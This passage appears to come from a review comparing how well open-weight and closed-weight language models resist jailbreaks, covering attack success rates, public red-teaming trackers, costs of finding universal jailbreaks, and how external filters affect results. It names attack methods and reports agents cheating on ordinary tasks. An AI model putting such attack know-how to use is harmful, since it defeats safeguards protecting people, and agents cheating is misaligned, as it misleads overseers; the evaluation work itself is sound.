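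This 21-point gap is similar to the gaps in the larger studies, but it could easily be chance. If the two groups were equally vulnerable and all the attacks were independent, the 14 attacks on open-weight models would include at most one of the nine strict failures about 11% of the time. The attacks also took fewer turns to succeed against the open-weight models, averaging two or fewer for both, compared with at least three for each of the four closed-weight models. Gemma was also on the jury that judged the replies, so its own score is less reliable than the others.

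### How the gap changes with the attack

Because Wang and colleagues ran so many attacks on the same models, their results also show how much the gap depends on the choice of attack. The open-weight models had the higher average ASR under 25 of the 26 text attacks, which is good evidence that the direction of the gap isn't peculiar to one method. Its size varied enormously:

| Attack | Type | Closed-weight average | Open-weight average | Gap |
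|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | single-turn | 32% | 81% | 49 points |
| PAIR | single-turn | 61% | 85% | 24 points |
| TAP | single-turn | 47% | 64% | 17 points |
| Crescendo | multi-turn | 37% | 49% | 12 points |
| ActorAttack | multi-turn | 41% | 53% | 12 points |
| X-Teaming | multi-turn | 83% | 93% | 10 points |
| EvoSynth | multi-turn | 97% | 100% | 3 points |
| Rainbow Teaming | multi-turn | 30% | 21% | −9 points |

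GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters prompt templates, and EvoSynth evolves programs that generate attacks. Rainbow Teaming, which searches for a varied set of attacks, is the only exception to the general direction.

The gap was much smaller for multi-turn attacks. Closed-weight models averaged 42.5% and open-weight models 49.6% across the seven methods that Wang and colleagues classify as multi-turn, a gap of 7 points, compared with 21 points across the 19 single-turn methods. Closed-weight developers may have trained their models mostly against familiar single-prompt attacks, which would give those models less of an advantage in a long conversation. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that safety training overfits to fixed templates.

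Another, simpler explanation is that attacks leave little room for a gap when they almost always succeed or almost always fail. EvoSynth succeeded almost every time on nearly every model, while two other multi-turn methods, RedQueen and Chain of Attack, failed on most goals. Crescendo and ActorAttack are more informative because their average success rates were closer to 50%, and both showed a gap of about 12 points. X-Teaming's average success rate was closer to 100%, and much of its 10-point gap comes from Claude Haiku 4.5. Without that model, the closed-weight average is 88%, only five points below the open-weight average.

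The attacks also differed in how many model calls they made. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made 9,705 and Crescendo made 1,161. Readers therefore can't tell from these results which attack works best for a given number of calls, but they can compare two targets under the same attack, because each attack used the same settings on every target.

### Poems, and differences between developers

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with harmful requests rewritten as verse. They reach a different conclusion about the gap, reporting "no systematic advantage for proprietary systems", and argue that a model's developer matters more than whether its weights are public.

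Each model received each poem once, in a new conversation, and the attack didn't adapt to the replies. The study therefore measures how well refusals generalize to an unfamiliar writing style, but it doesn't show how long a model would keep refusing a persistent attacker.

The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand and had DeepSeek-R1 convert 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. Three open-weight models judged the replies by majority vote, and people labeled a sample of 600 replies to check their judgments. On the 1,200 requests, the average attack success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

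Bisconti and colleagues say they compared the average ASRs of the two groups, but they don't report the averages. Their results for individual models give:

| Test | 13 closed-weight models | 12 open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 requests in prose | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| The same requests in verse | 33% | 54% | 21 points |
| 20 handwritten poems | 49% | 76% | 27 points |

The closed-weight models were more resistant on average, and their advantage was much larger in verse than in prose, but it was far from universal. On the requests converted to verse, Mistral's closed-weight Magistral Medium had the highest attack success rate of all 25 models, at 77%, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b was among the most resistant, at 9%.

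The claim about developers holds up better. Bisconti and colleagues support it by noting that the increase from prose to verse ranged from 3 points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's. This is a slightly unfair comparison, because the extremes of nine developers will usually be further apart than the averages of two large groups. A better test is to compare open-weight and closed-weight models from the same developer. Three developers had both kinds in the poetry study, and the other papers add two more comparisons:

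| Developer | Test | Closed-weight models | Open-weight models | Open-weight minus closed-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests in verse | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| Alibaba | Requests in verse | 55% | 69% | 14 points |
| Mistral | Requests in verse | 77% | 67% | −10 points |
| Alibaba | 26 text attacks | 38% | 46% | 8 points |
| Google | AMT-X, strict count | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | one goal fewer |

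Across the three developers with both open-weight and closed-weight models in the poetry study, the open-weight models' ASR was only about 5 points higher on average, compared with 21 points across all developers. OpenAI's open-weight models were also much more resistant than Alibaba's or Mistral's closed-weight ones. Most of the gap in this study therefore seems to come from which developers release their weights. The most resistant models on average were Anthropic's, all closed-weight, and the least resistant were DeepSeek's, all open-weight.

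These comparisons are rough because each involves two to five models, which may differ in size and release date as well as in whether their weights are open. Still, the result is similar without the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most resistant developers. The averages on the converted poems are then 57% for closed-weight models and 62% for open-weight ones.

Some developers' models also rank similarly across harnesses. A Claude model had the lowest ASR in the poetry study and in the studies by Wang and colleagues and Hagendorff and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another closed-weight model, did badly in all three, with ASRs between 66% and 71% on the converted poems, the 26 text attacks and the ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek's models were among the weakest each time. The studies used very different attacks and judges, so the similar results are probably not a coincidence and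 seem to reflect something lasting about how these companies build their models.

### What a shared harness leaves open

A judge can make different errors on different models, even when a study uses the same judge for all of them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. In Song and colleagues' tests on MultiBreak, GPT-4o-mini gave one open-weight DeepSeek model a far lower ASR than three other judges did. If it also missed harmful replies from open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' tests, the real gap is larger than 17 points.

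Several models also had more than one role. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a judge and a target, and Grok 3 was a judge and a target and also generated the harmful requests. All three judges in the poetry study were among the 25 targets. Language models tend to favor their own outputs when they judge, which could raise a model's ASR if it rates its own harmful answers as more useful, or lower it if it is more likely to rate them as safe.

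The choice of attacker can also hide differences between targets. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of goals, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. With Qwen as the only attacker, almost every target would have looked safe, and any gap between them would probably have been too small to report.

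The strength of an attack depends on both the attacker model and the program that directs it. When Hagendorff and colleagues replaced their reasoning-model attackers with DeepSeek-V3, only four of 900 replies got the top score, and they concluded that an attacker needs advanced reasoning. But in Young's tests, a later version, DeepSeek V3.1, succeeded on 83.9% of goals when Tempest's search program directed it. A ranking of targets that holds for one combination of model and program therefore needs checking with others.

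Even a very large difference between two models can reverse under another attack. PAIR, which refines a single prompt, succeeded on 38.5% of goals against the closed-weight GPT-5.2 and 90% against the open-weight MiniMax-M2. Mousetrap, which hides the request inside a logical puzzle, succeeded on 97.5% against GPT-5.2 and 3.5% against MiniMax-M2. Wang and colleagues ran both attacks in the same harness with the same judge, so each result is a fair comparison of the models under that attack. Averaging over many attacks makes the comparison less dependent on any one of them, but the average still depends on which attacks the researchers include, and it counts weak attacks as much as strong ones.

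Testers also can't tell from a shared harness why one model resists better than another. The targets in these studies differ in refusal training, size, age and developer, and most of the researchers reached them through hosted services with default settings. Young acknowledges that the results can't separate a model's own refusals from protections the service adds. To measure the effect of refusal training, a tester would need two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

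## Public trackers and independent expert testing

Research papers usually test a set of models once, and developers may replace those models within months. By late 2026, several organizations were testing new models on release and publishing public rankings. Other testers measured how much money or time it takes to find a reliable jailbreak. These results cover much newer models than most papers do, and some of the largest differences are between closed-weight models.

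### Gray Swan's tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The tracker contains 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks, one using requests for help with chemical weapons and the other using requests for help with biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and uses both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. A model's score is the chance that one attempt breaks its safeguards.

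In early December, the newest reports on the tracker included three models with scores on both benchmarks, all of them closed-weight:

| Closed-weight model | Developer | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attempt was about four times as likely to succeed on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra in the chemical test, and about twice as likely in the biological one. These rates are low, but they are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would break GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards 44% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 72% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures are probably lower, but an attacker who keeps trying still has a much better chance of success than the single-attempt rates.

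Gray Swan keeps the benchmark questions private so they stay out of training data, and it takes its attacks from public competitions. Participants have attacked 147 models since September 2024. This should reduce the bias from developing attacks on only a few models, though the attacks may still work less well on a model that was never in a competition.

Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), which covered the launch, says in its headline that open models fared worst. That finding is about how models behave as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and not about jailbreaks. One of the agent tests measures how often a model cheats to complete an ordinary task. According to Faisal, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed-weight models.

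### What a public competition measures

Gray Swan relaunched its competitions in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). In the round from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names they could not see. They broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages.

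Of the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of messages succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Nvidia has generally released the weights of its Nemotron models, so these results fit the usual pattern of closed models being more robust than open-weight ones. But they are weak evidence about the other 22 models, and the two groups have overlapped in every large comparison so far.

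These rates are not comparable with the attack success rates (ASRs) in Cisco's tests or the research papers, because Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt. If someone breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation, Gray Swan's method gives a break rate of 10%, while a test that scores whole conversations gives an ASR of 100%. Nemotron's 11.4% is therefore not evidence that it is more robust than Gemma 3 1B, the most resistant open-weight model in Cisco's first campaign, which had a multi-turn ASR of about 26%.

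The competition rates and the tracker's benchmark scores are similar, but this may be a coincidence. Both are rates per attempt, though a benchmark attempt can presumably be a whole multi-turn attack.

Only about a quarter of the participants, 1,179 people, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of them probably reused attacks that worked, so there were far fewer separate weaknesses than breaks. A model's break rate can also depend on who attacked it. If skilled participants spend most of their messages on the models that seem easiest, those models' rates will rise further. Hiding the models' names stops people from choosing targets by reputation, but they can still notice which anonymous model breaks most often.

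An automated harness avoids this problem by giving every model the same attacker and the same budget. A competition, however, brings in thousands of people with different ideas, and some may find a weakness that no attacker model would test for.

### Rankings that use ordinary harmful requests

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which measures whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". The firm plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions, which suggests that the current version uses prepared attacks rather than an attacker model that adapts to each reply. The index is therefore probably a poor guide to how well models resist attacks over a long conversation.

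The index also measures something broader than robustness. A model that refused everything would never help an attacker, but it would be useless, so the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusals count for more. This makes sense for a company choosing a model, but it can reverse the order of two models. Suppose that refusals made up two-thirds of the score:

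| Hypothetical model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 83.3 |
| B | 80% | 95% | 85.0 |

Model B ranks higher even though it complies with four times as many harmful requests. Readers interested in jailbreaks therefore need the refusal rates as well as the ranking.

Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, and left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. This choice is a strength because a model is less likely to lose points for sensibly answering a question that only sounds harmful. Any gap between closed-weight and open-weight models still partly reflects the firm's decision to run open-weight models without safety classifiers.

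A third ranking covers only open-weight models. It comes from Arena, a company that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is best known for ranking chatbots by users' blind votes. (Arena is separate from Gray Swan, which also calls its competitions Arena.) 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the preview of an agent safety test that Arena published in December 2026. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 models, which had tools but no internet connection. Other models judged whether the agent had helped.

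The average compliance rate was about 15%, but individual models ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, at 8.4%. FAR.AI had jailbroken the same model with success rates of up to 99.4%, so a low compliance rate on ordinary requests doesn't show that a model can resist an attack.

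Arena's test also measured the effect of simply repeating a request. On average, models carried out 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries. If every request had a 15% chance of success on each try, the figure would be 56%. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the share rose from 44.2% on one try to 68.3% over five, but it would have reached about 95% if every request had the same chance of success. The models apparently refuse some requests every time. A multi-turn attacker is useful to the extent that it can get models to carry out these requests.

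The models complied with 18.9% of requests involving fraud and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks. Compliance varied most with the model's first action, at 26.9% when it began by using a tool and 2.1% when it began by writing a reply. A model may go straight to its tools when a request looks harmless, so this doesn't prove that writing first makes it safer. In 29.5% of cases, according to 凤凰网, the model refused only after it had taken some action. A judge that reads only the final reply would miss that action and record a refusal.

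Arena says it will test closed-weight models by the same method. That would allow a direct comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models on ordinary requests, but not on conversations with a persistent attacker, because nobody follows up on the model's replies in this test.

Scores for hosted models can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, regularly runs BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores were stable, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. BioTIER doesn't involve jailbreaks, so it can't show whether resistance to attack also changed.

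### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, but a determined attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that succeeds on most harmful requests in a domain. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one for each of four closed-weight models.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and experts put together another 500. The researchers tested the combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded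 on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain.

| Closed-weight model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

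The costs for Grok and Gemini come from jailbreaks the researchers found, while the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker would probably need to spend more than this to find a universal jailbreak by the same method, if one exists.

A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol may well exist. If 0.3% of the combinations worked on the model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the random search can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that rate could mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though many would be near-copies of one another. Such a high number is less likely because the experts didn't find any.

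FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. About one random combination in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, compared with at most about one in 333 on the two strongest models. By these counts, universal jailbreaks are at least 20 times rarer on those two models, while the estimated cost of breaking them is at least 240 times higher. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the price of each trial and from other parts of the estimate, such as a correction for duplicate jailbreaks. Including the price is reasonable because attackers have to pay it, but it makes models that are more expensive to use look more secure. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost in other ways, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

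The announcement overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of those found at random worked in only one. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for the cyber domain alone. This is lower than the overall figure because the overall figure counts a jailbreak that works in several domains only once.

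Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The experts mostly had more success on the same weak points that the random search had found. Across the ten pairs of model and domain (two models, five domains), the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search may therefore be enough to show where a model is weak, though it greatly underestimates how easily an expert could exploit the weakness.

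Newer versions of a model were not always more robust. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came before the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

This edition of the leaderboard included no open-weight models, but FAR.AI's separate test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May provides a rough comparison. Struppek and colleagues' attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain they tested, far above the leaderboard's 75% threshold. Many attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also exceeded that threshold, so by this standard they look more like DeepSeek-V4-Pro than like the other two closed-weight models.

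The leaderboard measures automated attacks but excludes adaptive ones, which repeatedly query the target and change the attack in response. Timm and colleagues plan to add these later. Some of their combinations include follow-up messages, but these are fixed in advance. An attacker model that revises its attack after each refusal could therefore break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol much more easily than the tested attacks do.

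### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its definition is more demanding than FAR.AI's. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, describes a universal jailbreak as something a user can rely on throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. The institute had found one for every model it had tried to break, but the time varied enormously:

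| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | over 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Latest models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
| Open-weight and closed-weight models | not given | not given | 15 |

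The last ratio is the most relevant to the gap between the two groups, and it has the least support. The written summary published with the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, but Davies gives no times for this comparison in the talk itself. He says there has been much less progress on safeguards when attackers can change the weights directly and remove any protections they like. If the figure of 15 refers to such attacks, it measures a different risk from a conversation with an attacker model and shouldn't be compared with the gaps from multi-turn tests.

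Even at face value, the 15-fold difference is half the 30-fold difference that the subject of the request made within a single model. Developers have put much more effort into blocking help with biological weapons than into most other harms. A comparison that used biological requests for a closed-weight model and general requests for an open-weight model could therefore show a 30-fold difference even if the two models were equally robust. Davies attributes the improvement over time mainly to this targeted investment and much less to general capability.

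Time is an easy measure to understand, and it applies to any method of attack, including ones that a program can't carry out. But Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on what the testers already know. The team broke the 10-minute model with a public attack they were familiar with. A team that had never seen that attack might have needed hours, which would have made the same model look far more robust. Testers also improve, so times from different years are hard to compare. A model that took seven hours in 2025 might take the same team much less time now.

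### The disagreement over GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI both tested GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, with apparently opposite results. The institute tested the model before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked over long autonomous tasks, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI published a summary of these findings on 9 July (Forlini and Kahn, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities*, 2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in any domain, according to its results from the week of 13 July.

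The tests differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | before release | after release |
| Access | privileged access to the system's inner workings | not described as privileged |
| Search | by expert testers | prepared techniques combined at random or by experts |
| Result for cyber misuse | universal jailbreaks, often within hours | none in 1,500 combinations |

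OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported and worked to block them, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system than the institute did. OpenAI didn't describe the fixes, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Stanislav Fort, who founded the AI security company AISLE, similarly told Forlini and Kahn that blocking the reported attacks was necessary but didn't deal with the whole category.

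The more important difference is probably how each test searches for attacks. FAR.AI's toolkit can't change its approach when the model refuses, while human testers can study a refusal and design a new attack. Privileged access would also have helped the testers, and Forlini and Kahn note that a normal user couldn't easily get it. The findings can therefore both be correct, since GPT-5.6 resisted a large sample of ready-made attacks, while the experts who got past its safeguards before release had time, skill and inside access.

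Claude Fable 5, the other model that FAR.AI couldn't break, also got its leaderboard score of zero after someone else had found a serious weakness in it. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards against cyber misuse days after its release on 9 June. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled the model for all users because it couldn't check their nationalities. FAR.AI tested it about a month later.

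Testers without inside access can also get past a chatbot's refusals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first and then gave information that GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests in two scenarios are too few to show how often such an approach works or which chatbot is the most robust, and GAO didn't include an open-weight model. But the tests do show that a leading closed-weight product may refuse a request and then comply on a second approach, even when the person asking appears to be an ordinary user.

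Findings from pre-release testing can change the model being tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with OpenAI's external classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The assessment took less than three weeks. A published pre-release result may therefore describe a version that no customer used, and a later test of the released model may not reveal a weakness the developer fixed only days earlier.

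To find out how much of the disagreement over GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI's fixes, FAR.AI would need to run its 1,500 combinations on the version the UK institute tested. If they failed there too, the fixes couldn't explain why FAR.AI found nothing. To measure what inside access contributed, the UK testers could attack the released model as ordinary customers. Running an adaptive attacker model on the same version would then show whether an automated attack can find the kind of weakness the human experts found.

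## How much of the gap comes from filters outside the model

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a closed-weight service may block requests its model would have answered, while an open-weight model often runs without a filter. For requests about biological weapons, filters clearly make a large difference. Their effect on the multi-turn comparisons is harder to estimate, because those studies mostly don't report whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange.

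### What a tester meets

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) separates safeguards that change the model, such as refusal training, from those that operate once people are using it, such as monitoring and access control. Someone attacking a hosted model can meet four kinds of safeguard outside its refusal training:

| Safeguard | What it examines | What the tester sees |
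|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The message, before the model receives it | An error or a block, with no reply from the model |
| Output filter | The reply, sometimes while the model is writing it | A missing reply, or one that stops partway |
| Internal monitor | Numerical activity inside the model as it works | Usually the same as an output block |
| Account-level action | A user's requests over time | Later requests fail, whatever they ask for |

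Using an API instead of a chat app doesn't necessarily avoid these filters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogs vendors' documented safeguards, Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its own servers. When a classifier blocks a reply, the API reports a refusal as the reason the reply ended, so a test program that saves this field can count these blocks separately. OpenAI's moderation service is a separate tool that affects a test only if the tester calls it.

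Account-level blocks are a particular problem for automated red-teaming. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company may block a user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests after suspicious biology or chemistry activity, and that a whole organization can lose its access after repeated violations. An attacker model working through a list of harmful goals produces this kind of activity. If the test program records the resulting errors as failed attacks, the target will seem to become more robust partway through the test.

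### One model with and without a filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without external filters. The company wrote rules defining permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples from them, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply partway.

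In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate for ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The drop of almost 82 points in jailbreak success is nearly five times the 17-point gap that Wang and colleagues found between the closed-weight and open-weight averages with 26 text attacks. A filter could therefore produce a gap of that size between models trained the same way.

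The 4.4% doesn't measure how well the system resists an attacker who adapts after each block. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online as a public challenge in February 2025. Four participants got past it on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

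The first output classifier judged replies without the conversation around them, which is a weakness against multi-turn attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each reply in context. To save computation, lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. The system also uses probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It refused 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth as much computation as the basic version of the new classifier. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and other companies' filters may be much less effective.

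Outside testing suggests that Anthropic's safeguards also matter a great deal for plain requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 398 hazardous biology prompts, without jailbreaks or follow-up messages. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of them, while the same-generation Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, while the larger models of its generation refused about 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter protections Anthropic applies to its most capable models.

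The larger models may also have had different refusal training, so filters may not account for the whole difference of 50 to 60 points. Still, the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, more than either of the two weaker Claude models. A comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models on this subject could therefore favor either group, depending on which Claude model the tester picked.

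### Open-weight models behind a filter

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists several filters that anyone can put around an open-weight model. One of them, ShieldGemma 9B, checks prompts and replies for dangerous, hateful, harassing or sexually explicit content, but only in English.

A rough calculation shows how much such a filter might do. An output filter has the same task as a judge, which is to recognize a harmful reply, so it should let through about the share of successful attacks that it would miss as a judge:

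remaining ASR = (1 − TPR) × original ASR

In JailbreakBench, Llama Guard recognized 39.1% of successful attacks and Llama Guard 2 recognized 89.1%. The eight open-weight models Cisco tested had an average multi-turn attack success rate of 64.2%. If the filters caught the same shares of those attacks, Llama Guard would reduce the rate to about 39% and Llama Guard 2 would reduce it to about 7%, well below the 27.5% average of the closed-weight models Cisco tested.

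The second figure is too optimistic for a real conversation. An attacker can retry after a block or spread the harmful content over several replies, and Llama Guard 2 also flagged 13.2% of the replies that experts had not counted as successful attacks. Still, the calculation suggests that a free filter could reverse the ranking of the two groups. This would be easy to test by running the same attacker model against the same open-weight models with and without a filter. The filter would help only on services that keep it running.

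Some hosts already filter open-weight models without making this obvious. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a study of malicious-code requests, used gpt-oss-120b as one of five judges through a free service. The host rejected 123 of the harmful prompts, including 115 of the 520 from one collection, but accepted harmless test messages. The paper concludes that a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. If gpt-oss-120b had been the target, a tester might have attributed the 22% refusal rate on that collection to the model's training.

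Filters on some hosted services also block harmless material. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game built from Wikipedia abstracts, in which two of six providers rejected some of the text. Z.ai's service for GLM-5.3 refused every prompt that contained 1,024 abstracts. Moonshot's service for Kimi K3 refused seven of eight games of that size, and it let one prompt through twice before blocking it ten times in a row.

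Shorter prompts passed on both services, probably because they were less likely to contain a passage that triggered the filter. In a multi-turn test, each call usually includes the conversation so far, so later calls contain more text that could trigger the filter, and the model may look more robust than it is. But an attacker can get past an inconsistent filter by resending a blocked message.

Hosts differ in more than their filters. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that providers of the same open-weight model may also use different context windows, which limit how much text the model can take in, and different quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Either could affect refusals. To measure the effect of the host, a tester would need to attack the same checkpoint on their own computer and on several services. Microsoft's Foundry would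 allow a cleaner test of filtering alone because its filters are optional.

### When a block hides what the model would have done

BioTIER counts a block by the service as a refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same benchmark and does the same, and it also counts successful calls that return no content as refusals. This is reasonable for measuring what users can get from a service, but it combines the model's behavior with the filter's.

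Marshall and colleagues also looked at how each refusal came about, which turned out to be important when they tested four closed-weight models again on 2 July 2026:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | 2 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | about 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 points |

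In the first run, in May, Gemini wrote all its refusals itself. In July, almost all of them were blocks by the API. SecureBio, which developed the benchmark, interprets this as a new or stricter filter, not a change in the model. In May, Gemini refused slightly fewer prompts than gpt-oss-120b, the best open-weight model. By July it refused 26 points more, so the closed-weight model had gained a large lead, apparently without any new refusal training.

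The Gemini result also shows why counting blocks separately isn't always enough. If a service refuses whenever either the model or the filter would, then:

total refused = refused by model + blocked by filter − overlap

If the model itself didn't change, it would still have refused about 45.5% of the prompts in July. The filter blocked about 73.5%, which was also the total share blocked or refused, so the filter must have blocked nearly everything the model would have refused, as well as another 28% of the prompts. Based on the July results alone, Gemini's own refusal rate could have been anywhere from about 0% to 73.5%, but a tester who saw only those results might have concluded that it almost never refused such prompts.

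Artificial Analysis also distinguishes API refusals from model refusals in its Safety Index. The open-weight models ran without classifiers, so all their refusals should come from the models. But a blocked request to a closed-weight model doesn't show how the model would have responded. When an output filter blocks a reply, the developer can see what the model wrote, but outside testers usually can't.

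Some studies try to infer the presence of a filter from patterns in the refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts and found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high on Anthropic's service as elsewhere. It attributes this to the service rather than the model's weights because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals fell under the same reason code. But the study seems to have assigned that code itself when classifying the replies, and a model with thorough refusal training might also refuse in a standard way.

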